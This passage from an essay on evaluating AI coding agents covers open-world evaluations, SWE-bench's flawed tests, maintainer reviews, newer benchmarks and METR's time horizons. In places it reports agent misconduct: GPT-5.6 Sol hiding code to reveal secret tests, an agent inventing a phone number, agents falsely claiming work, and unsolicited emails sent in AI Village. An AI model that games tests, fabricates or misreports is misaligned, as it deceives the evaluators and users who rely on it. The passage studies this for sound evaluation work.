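Anecdotes are still useful for decisions that depend only on whether something is possible. For example, a company that reviews apps needs to know whether agents can submit them, even if most attempts fail, because a spammer can try again.

Anecdotes also expose failures that nobody has thought to test for. A benchmark that only checks whether a program works will not detect an agent that falsely claims to have removed code. In AI Village, a long-running project that gives agents open-ended goals and their own computers, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. People noticed because they were looking at the agents' actions and not just at a score.

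Users can also describe a new model on the day they get it, while updating a benchmark can take months. By 4 January 2026, Willison was calling GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 an "inflection point" that had opened up much harder coding problems. Willison (2026), in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, reports a similar verdict from Max Woolf, who had doubted coding agents. Woolf gave the agents tasks that would have taken him months and found that they "keep doing them correctly". A sceptic's change of mind is better evidence than an enthusiast's praise, although sceptics who try an agent and remain unimpressed have less reason to write about it.

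Personal use can also reveal differences that benchmarks miss. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with nearly identical benchmark scores. People who used the models found the real differences, especially in how the models behaved over long tasks.

### Running one case properly

Kapoor and colleagues propose a method called open-world evaluation, which is meant to keep these advantages and remove some of the weaknesses. Evaluators give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and study in detail what it does. The paper lists five features: a real setting with live services, a task that would take a person days or weeks, a small number of tasks, permission for people to help with incidental obstacles, and an assessment based mainly on the agent's logs. An evaluation need not have all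 five. For example, Carlini's compiler qualifies even though the agents worked in a sandbox.

The group's own project is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, an agent had to write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The evaluators kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, which includes security certificates, a published privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by Apple's staff.

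The evaluators used Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness suited to long tasks and web browsing, and gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. Preparing this took about eight hours of human work and $50. They did two dry runs, stopping before submission, to find faults in the set-up. They also told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

In the main run, the agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes for $25. Apple approved it ten days later. Checking on the review in the meantime cost about $975, even though the agent cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being told to, partly by passing the checks to sub-agents. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the evaluators' own approval step or a harness crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not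 find login details it already had.

The logs showed that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which a pass-or-fail result would have hidden. The evaluators suspect that their own rule about avoidable requests may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app despite a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot in the store listing, so Apple's approval is only a rough check on quality.

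The evidence of reliability is still one success in one full run. The 5% limit applies only if the group would also have published a failure. A failure is more likely to be published in a regular series than in a personal post, and Princeton University, where several of the researchers work, describes a plan for new experiments every one to two months. Even a 5% success rate would matter to Apple, because a spammer paying $25 an attempt would spend $500 on average for each published app, plus the cost of monitoring the reviews. The group told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it.

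Even careful evaluations have limits. Chance differences between runs can be larger than the differences between two agents, so a few runs are not enough to rank them. When people help an agent, it is harder to separate their work from the agent's. An agent that repeats the task next year may find a solution that has since appeared online. Evaluators can still favour tasks where success is easy to recognise. The CRUX experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

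Making clear what a project is meant to measure can prevent some arguments about its results. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests and could compile the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard compiler, with optimisations switched off. One of the first complaints from users was that it failed on "hello world", a short program for beginners. Enthusiasts said that months of expert work had been done in two weeks, while critics said that no professional would use the compiler. Kapoor and colleagues think that much of this disagreement arose because the project had not made clear what it was measuring. It provided strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce professional-quality software.

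Outsiders can check such interpretations if they have the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the record they need into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs include the instructions, the tools and the harness settings, and execution covers what the agent does in its loop. With this record, a reader can tell whether the agent solved a problem or found a way around it, and whether a failure came from the model or the harness. But logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even a careful analysis may miss something that other people might find if the logs are published.

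### What a report should include

Most of the missing facts are easy to supply, because the person who ran the agent already knows them. For a report to count as evidence of what agents can do, its author should state:

- what ability the project was meant to test, and what would have counted as failure;
- who chose the task and why, and what existing code, tests or solutions the agent could use;
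- how many attempts there were, including dry runs and abandoned ones, and how each ended;
- when and why people stepped in, and what they did;
- the date, the versions of the model and harness, and the prompts and settings;
- the cost of tokens and computing, and the hours of human work, including preparation and checking;
- who checked the result, how they did it, and what faults they found;
- where others can read the full logs.

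## Grading real code: automated tests and maintainers' judgment

Benchmarks routinely supply most of these details. Every agent gets the same tasks under the same conditions, and failures count as much as successes. The results then depend heavily on the scorer, the program or person that decides whether finished code passes. For ordinary software, the scorer is usually a set of automated tests. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, released in 2023.

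### From an old bug to a task

Users and developers of open-source software report bugs and request features in posts called issues, usually on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Whoever fixes an issue sends the project a pull request, which normally includes tests for the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench turns these issues and pull requests into tasks.

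Each task starts from an issue that someone has already fixed in one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to those files. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group, called regression tests, passed before the fix and should still pass. They check that the patch has not broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

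Grading with automated tests takes little human effort, because nobody has to read the code. But the hidden tests come from the original pull request, and their author wrote them to check one particular fix.

Suppose a program has a function, `find_tags`, that lists the hashtags in a message. The issue complains that a tag used twice is listed twice, and asks for each tag to appear once. The programmer who originally fixed this also happened to sort the tags alphabetically, so the hidden test passes only if `find_tags("#red #blue #red")` returns `["blue", "red"]`. A fix that removes the duplicates but keeps the tags in their original order does what the issue asks and still fails the test.

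One agent removes every repeat and keeps the tags in the order they appear in the message. Its function returns `["red", "blue"]`, as the issue asked, but fails the test. Another agent sorts the tags and then removes only one repeat of each. Its function returns `["blue", "red"]` and passes, although it would still list a tag twice if the message used it three times. A maintainer who read both patches would probably accept only the first.

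Automated tests can reject a good patch (a false negative) or accept a bad one (a false positive). In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the tasks most likely to cause these errors. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and the 500 problems that remained became SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

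Those scores also depended on who ran the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research organisation runs the benchmark. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that do not work reliably on its computers, cuts off internet access, and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the real fix. When Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. Scores from before the upgrade therefore can't be compared with those from after it.

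### How the tests wore out

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts per problem. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

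In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue requested that a tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

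The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems that were audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 were not audited. That 16% is still well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch had estimated earlier. A model that solved everything except those 82 problems would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had almost no room left to improve legitimately. Some models did solve problems that looked nearly impossible, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of the tasks or their fixes from memory, which is evidence of contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch now labels it "Flawed".

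OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the benchmark's public tasks come from projects whose licences make their code less attractive as training data, and that others come from start-ups' private code. People also wrote requirements for each task, sometimes including the names the tests expect, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. The best models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, when they already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

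Eight months later the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each one in its own repository, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers examined each suspicious task, which put the number of broken tasks at 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

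Models must be passing many of the broken tasks, because one scored 80.3%, and no model could score above 70% if the broken 30% were all impossible. Some of these tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original fix. Since the faults can both raise and lower a score, allowing for 30% bad tasks would not correct it.

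### What maintainers thought of code that passed

For its first audit, OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so it was much more likely to find strict tests than lax ones. In March 2026, METR published a study of patches that had passed the tests, in which it asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the code.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, of which 265 had passed the automated tests. The agents' patches came from Epoch's earlier runs with three older Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

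The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly, and did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason for the request. They also estimated how much progress every patch had made towards something they could merge.

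The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had really merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. On average they thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably close calls. METR treated 68% as the rate that a good patch can expect from these reviewers and adjusted the agents' results to match:

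adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with a patch the maintainers would merge / 0.68

A model with mergeable patches for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the automated tests counted as rejections.

The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of the tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment. Before adjustment, the maintainers would have merged roughly 39% of the agents' test-passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. After adjustment, a little under half of the agents' passing patches would still not be merged.

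The 68% rests on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The model with 34% in the example above would then have an adjusted rate between 43% and 63%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The gap remains whichever rate is used, and it appeared in all three projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. It also remained under a more forgiving standard, which passed a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way there.

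### Why they refused

The maintainers chose from three reasons for refusing a patch: it failed to solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A fair number of refusals were for the most serious reason, that the patch did not properly solve the problem even though it had passed every test, which is the `find_tags` error occurring in real projects.

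The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely increased the share of patches that maintainers would merge, but many patches moved from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on quality. That change raises the test score but not the merge rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the newest Claude models but wrote noticeably worse code by the maintainers' standards.

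METR also had to assume that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions. METR checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a maintainer would have merged the patch. The sample was small and not random. The two organisations also asked different questions, since a patch can behave correctly, fail an unfair test, and still be too untidy to merge.

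### How far the result carries

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent submitted one patch and received no feedback on it, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. One round of comments, or a prompt explaining the project's conventions, might have resolved many of the complaints about quality. Epoch's harness at the time was also simple.

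The reviews also differed somewhat from normal ones. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks that usually run on every pull request, the issues were old, and a maintainer may have recognised a human patch from the project's history. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because many projects would demand tests.

The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the study provides little direct evidence about those of late 2026. It also doesn't establish whether the gap was closing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects even large gaps to close quickly because AI capabilities double every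 three to six months. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take humans about 50 minutes if tests decided success, but only at tasks of about 8 minutes if maintainers did. The tasks vary too little in length for these estimates to be precise.

### Writing the maintainer's judgment into the grade

Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow and expensive. They can instead write down in advance what they would object to. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses this approach, developed at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition keeps the tasks private.

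Each task comes with a weighted list of criteria. Some are blockers, faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. The others cover matters such as style and readability. The score for one attempt is

- 0, if the patch fails any blocker;
- otherwise, the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

Cognition runs each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reports the score from the best level. A patch can clear all the blockers and still lose marks for style, so the share of mergeable patches at that level is at least as high as the score.

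Several features are meant to prevent the errors in the `find_tags` example. A language model can adapt the tests to the names and wording an agent chose, so that a correct patch doesn't fail because of them. While designing a task, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria, then checks that an unusual but valid one passes. The agent's own tests are also graded, and they must fail on the old code, because a test that passes with the bug still there doesn't detect it.

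One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test of the output wouldn't catch the problem. The maintainer marked this as a blocker because anyone who later changes where warnings go would move only the first line. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have accepted the code. After all, METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged.

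In June 2026 Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By 5 October Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 on the set of 100, according to Cognition's data as reproduced by LLM Reference. These scores suggest rapid progress on the weakness that METR measured, but they are not strictly comparable because Cognition revised the benchmark between them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the revised version gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online. Cognition also sells an agent that competes on the benchmark, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. The claim that the benchmark makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro comes from Cognition's own analysis.

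### Other successors

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, all done at the command line, where a user controls a computer by typing instructions. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with its own computer environment, a human-written solution, and tests. No agent reached 65% at the time. By October 2026, a corrected version 2.1 was nearly too easy to distinguish the best agents. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its independent ranking, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, where the top score is 87.6%.

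Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 harder tasks in fields from databases to mathematical proofs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on it, down from 83.8% on version 2.1. Before accepting a task, the organisers test it with agents that try to solve it and one that tries to cheat. For version 4.0, they removed eight tasks, including two that all the latest models solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. They also repaired 19 others and gave agents eight hours for each task. The organisers now number versions as software developers do, so a change to the first number means that everyone must rerun their agents, while a change to the second means only that old results must be regraded. Revising the benchmark in this way is a practical response to the decay of SWE-bench, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. Scores roughly doubled between the first results on version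 3.0 and the latest on 4.0, partly because models improved and partly because the tasks and time limits changed.

SWE-bench also has no tasks that require an agent to build a program from nothing. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 20 programming projects from university courses, some of which start with an empty folder. Tests, with partial credit, make up 80% of the grade, and a language model's review of the code makes up the other 20%. The best combination, Codex with GPT-5, scored 77.85 out of 100, and the overall acceptance rate across all agents was 27%. Scores were lower on projects that started empty, and the size of the drop depended on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score fell from 66 on projects with some existing code to 32 on empty ones in Codex, but only from 71 to 60 in Cursor, another coding tool.

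Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) draws its tasks from companies' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen, in areas such as billing and tax. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* uses public projects but tests skills that SWE-bench does not. The best models scored below 45% at writing tests and about 30% at answering detailed questions about how a large program works. Scale changed the test-writing tasks in July 2026 because newer models had started to look up the real fixes.

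Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* has the most recent of the leading results, from late November 2026:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Leading result | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67.2% | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.6% | Vals AI, October 2026 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 100 | Claude Opus 5.5, 54.6 points | Cognition, via LLM Reference, October 2026 |
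| Real-SWE | 10 | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8% | Specific Labs, September 2026 |
| ProjDevBench | 20 | GPT-5 in Codex, 77.85 points | Lu and colleagues, February 2026 |

The names in the third column are somewhat uncertain. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra were within about three points of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about the margin of error that Snorkel AI gives for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark (±3.1 points). The harness can change a model's score by more than the gap between leaders. Terminal-Bench's official ranking for version 2.1 lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and at 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness, Terminus 2.

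The private company code in Real-SWE is probably the closest of these to what most programmers are paid to work on, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. Each of eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task eight times, for 640 runs in total, so a score of 38.8% means 31 successes in 80 attempts. We can't tell from more attempts at the same tasks whether ten others would have been easier, and an agent that always solves a given task scores ten percentage points higher than if it always failed that task.

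## Measuring capability by the length of the task

A benchmark percentage depends on how hard the tasks are, so we cannot tell whether 67.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a better result than 38.8% on Real-SWE. METR avoids this problem by measuring how long each task takes people. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, so the horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone.

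### From timed people to a curve

METR's suite at the start of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. One of the longest tasks METR has used is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without duplicating any. Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the task's specification is 3,000 words long and that the human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes.

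To get these times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, times of two and eight hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary mean is five. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

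The agent then attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's human time, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, b, determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from eight to sixteen.

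A program finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks. METR estimates the margin of error by repeating the fit many times on random samples of its tasks and attempts.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to work out the slope. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so

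b × (log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) = ln 4

b = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

Since exp(0.41) is about 1.5, every doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.5. The odds are even at 4 hours 49 minutes and 2 to 3 at twice that length, which is a 40% chance. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings above the horizon, so

P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 × 1.73)) ≈ 0.33

The same curve gives a success rate of about 72% on tasks that take a person one hour, so an agent with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail more than a quarter of them.

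This also explains why the 80% horizon is so short. Raising the odds of success from even to 4 to 1 requires halving the task's length 3.4 times, which means dividing it by almost 11. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

The slope is shallow because the time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it is for an agent. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a curve with only two parameters can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere.

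METR (2026) tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR reads both figures from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. Errors in the human times also tend to push the 80% figure down.

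### The series to 2026

Two changes in early 2026 make it risky to compare horizons from different dates. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53. In March, it corrected a mistake in the fitting program that had penalised steep slopes and made every curve a little too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | Original suite (170 tasks) | Suite 1.1 (228 tasks) | Suite 1.1 after the March 2026 correction |
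|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | on METR's chart from May 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

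The rounded figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the last column come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate of GPT-4's fell by 35%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster. The time the best horizon takes to double fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. Measured since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

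The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the period chosen. Time horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, about sevenfold if they double every 131 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It calculated these doubling times before the March correction, which lowered the time horizons of recent models more than those of early ones and so makes growth look a little slower.

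Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal amounts of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through most of the easier range between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Some of the rapid growth in those years may have occurred because difficulty rises so little across that range.

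### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. It has very few that are long enough for the newest models. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval for the early version of Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours. These intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the chart which model is better. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

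A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of most other models changed by only 5% to 10%. Four machine-learning tasks accounted for nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 solved three of them every time and the fourth in 86% of attempts, whereas Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is simply very good at this type of task, of which the suite contains several.

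The human times are also least certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. It calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.5, though METR considers the method very uncertain.

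### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Suppose an agent tries a task eight times, solves it honestly twice, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the four attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice made an enormous difference:

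| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, models would need about 20 months to improve that much. The highest figure is nearly ten times as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on extending the curve into a range where METR has no data. Discarding the attempts left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

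METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. The 11.3-hour estimate, which follows METR's usual rules, would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

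### Objections and METR's replies

Critics argue that the tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them contrived and points to differences that METR itself lists: the agent does not have to deal with anyone else, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. METR accepts most of this. It compares a two-hour task in its suite to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

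The suite consists of tasks that a program can grade, which probably favours agents too, because AI companies train models on such tasks by rewarding attempts that pass. METR (2026) concedes that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance in real use. METR's study of SWE-bench patches supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much shorter horizon when maintainers judged its code than when tests did.

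In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon for work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. This is a strong argument against using the chart to predict when agents will take over research, but a weaker one against the horizons themselves, because METR never claimed that they apply to all work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

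Marcus rejects the idea of using human time to measure difficulty, and METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy. Some evidence supports Marcus. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer. The METR researcher who discusses this result has no explanation for it.

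Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that top engineers would be faster. If the group took twice as long as it should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would change if METR misjudged the length of long tasks by a larger factor than that of short ones, which is a real possibility because it timed people on few of the long ones.

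The horizon also leaves out cost. Two agents that pass the same tasks get the same horizon, even if one costs ten times as much to run. The original study gave agents enough tokens for their success rate to level off, but if an agent keeps improving as it spends more, its horizon depends on the budget the evaluators chose. METR discusses this problem in a review of alternative measures and describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person's improvement on a problem equals the agent's.

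Finally, a 50% chance of success is too low for most practical purposes. METR says that people can't safely delegate every task shorter than an agent's horizon, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

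The METR researcher who answers many of these objections considers the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon. This seems right, because a twofold error matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours, but it is larger than most differences between rival models.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new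 evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The new tasks address the shortage of long tasks that made horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable. They also change the suite again, so new estimates may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

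## Benchmarks built from machine-learning experiments

Each attempt in METR's time-horizon suite passes or fails, but a machine-learning experiment usually ends in a number, such as a loss or an accuracy. A loss of 1.45 on Shakespeare could be excellent or disappointing, depending on the code the agent started from, how long it could train and how many tries it had. Benchmark designers have to set these conditions in advance, and their choices can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

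### The working parts

Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, describe a benchmark of seven small projects that each run on one graphics card. The design follows the loop of Karpathy's autoresearch, and the first project is to train a small model on Shakespeare, as in the learning-rate example. For this project, the parts of the benchmark are:

- Starting files: the text, written instructions, a simple training script that already works, and a locked script that prepares the data and computes the score.
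- Permitted edits: the agent may write its own training scripts, but it may not change the locked script, go online, install packages or load a model that someone else has trained.
- Budget: 40 minutes on one A100 GPU (up to two hours for the other projects), after which a watchdog program stops the agent.
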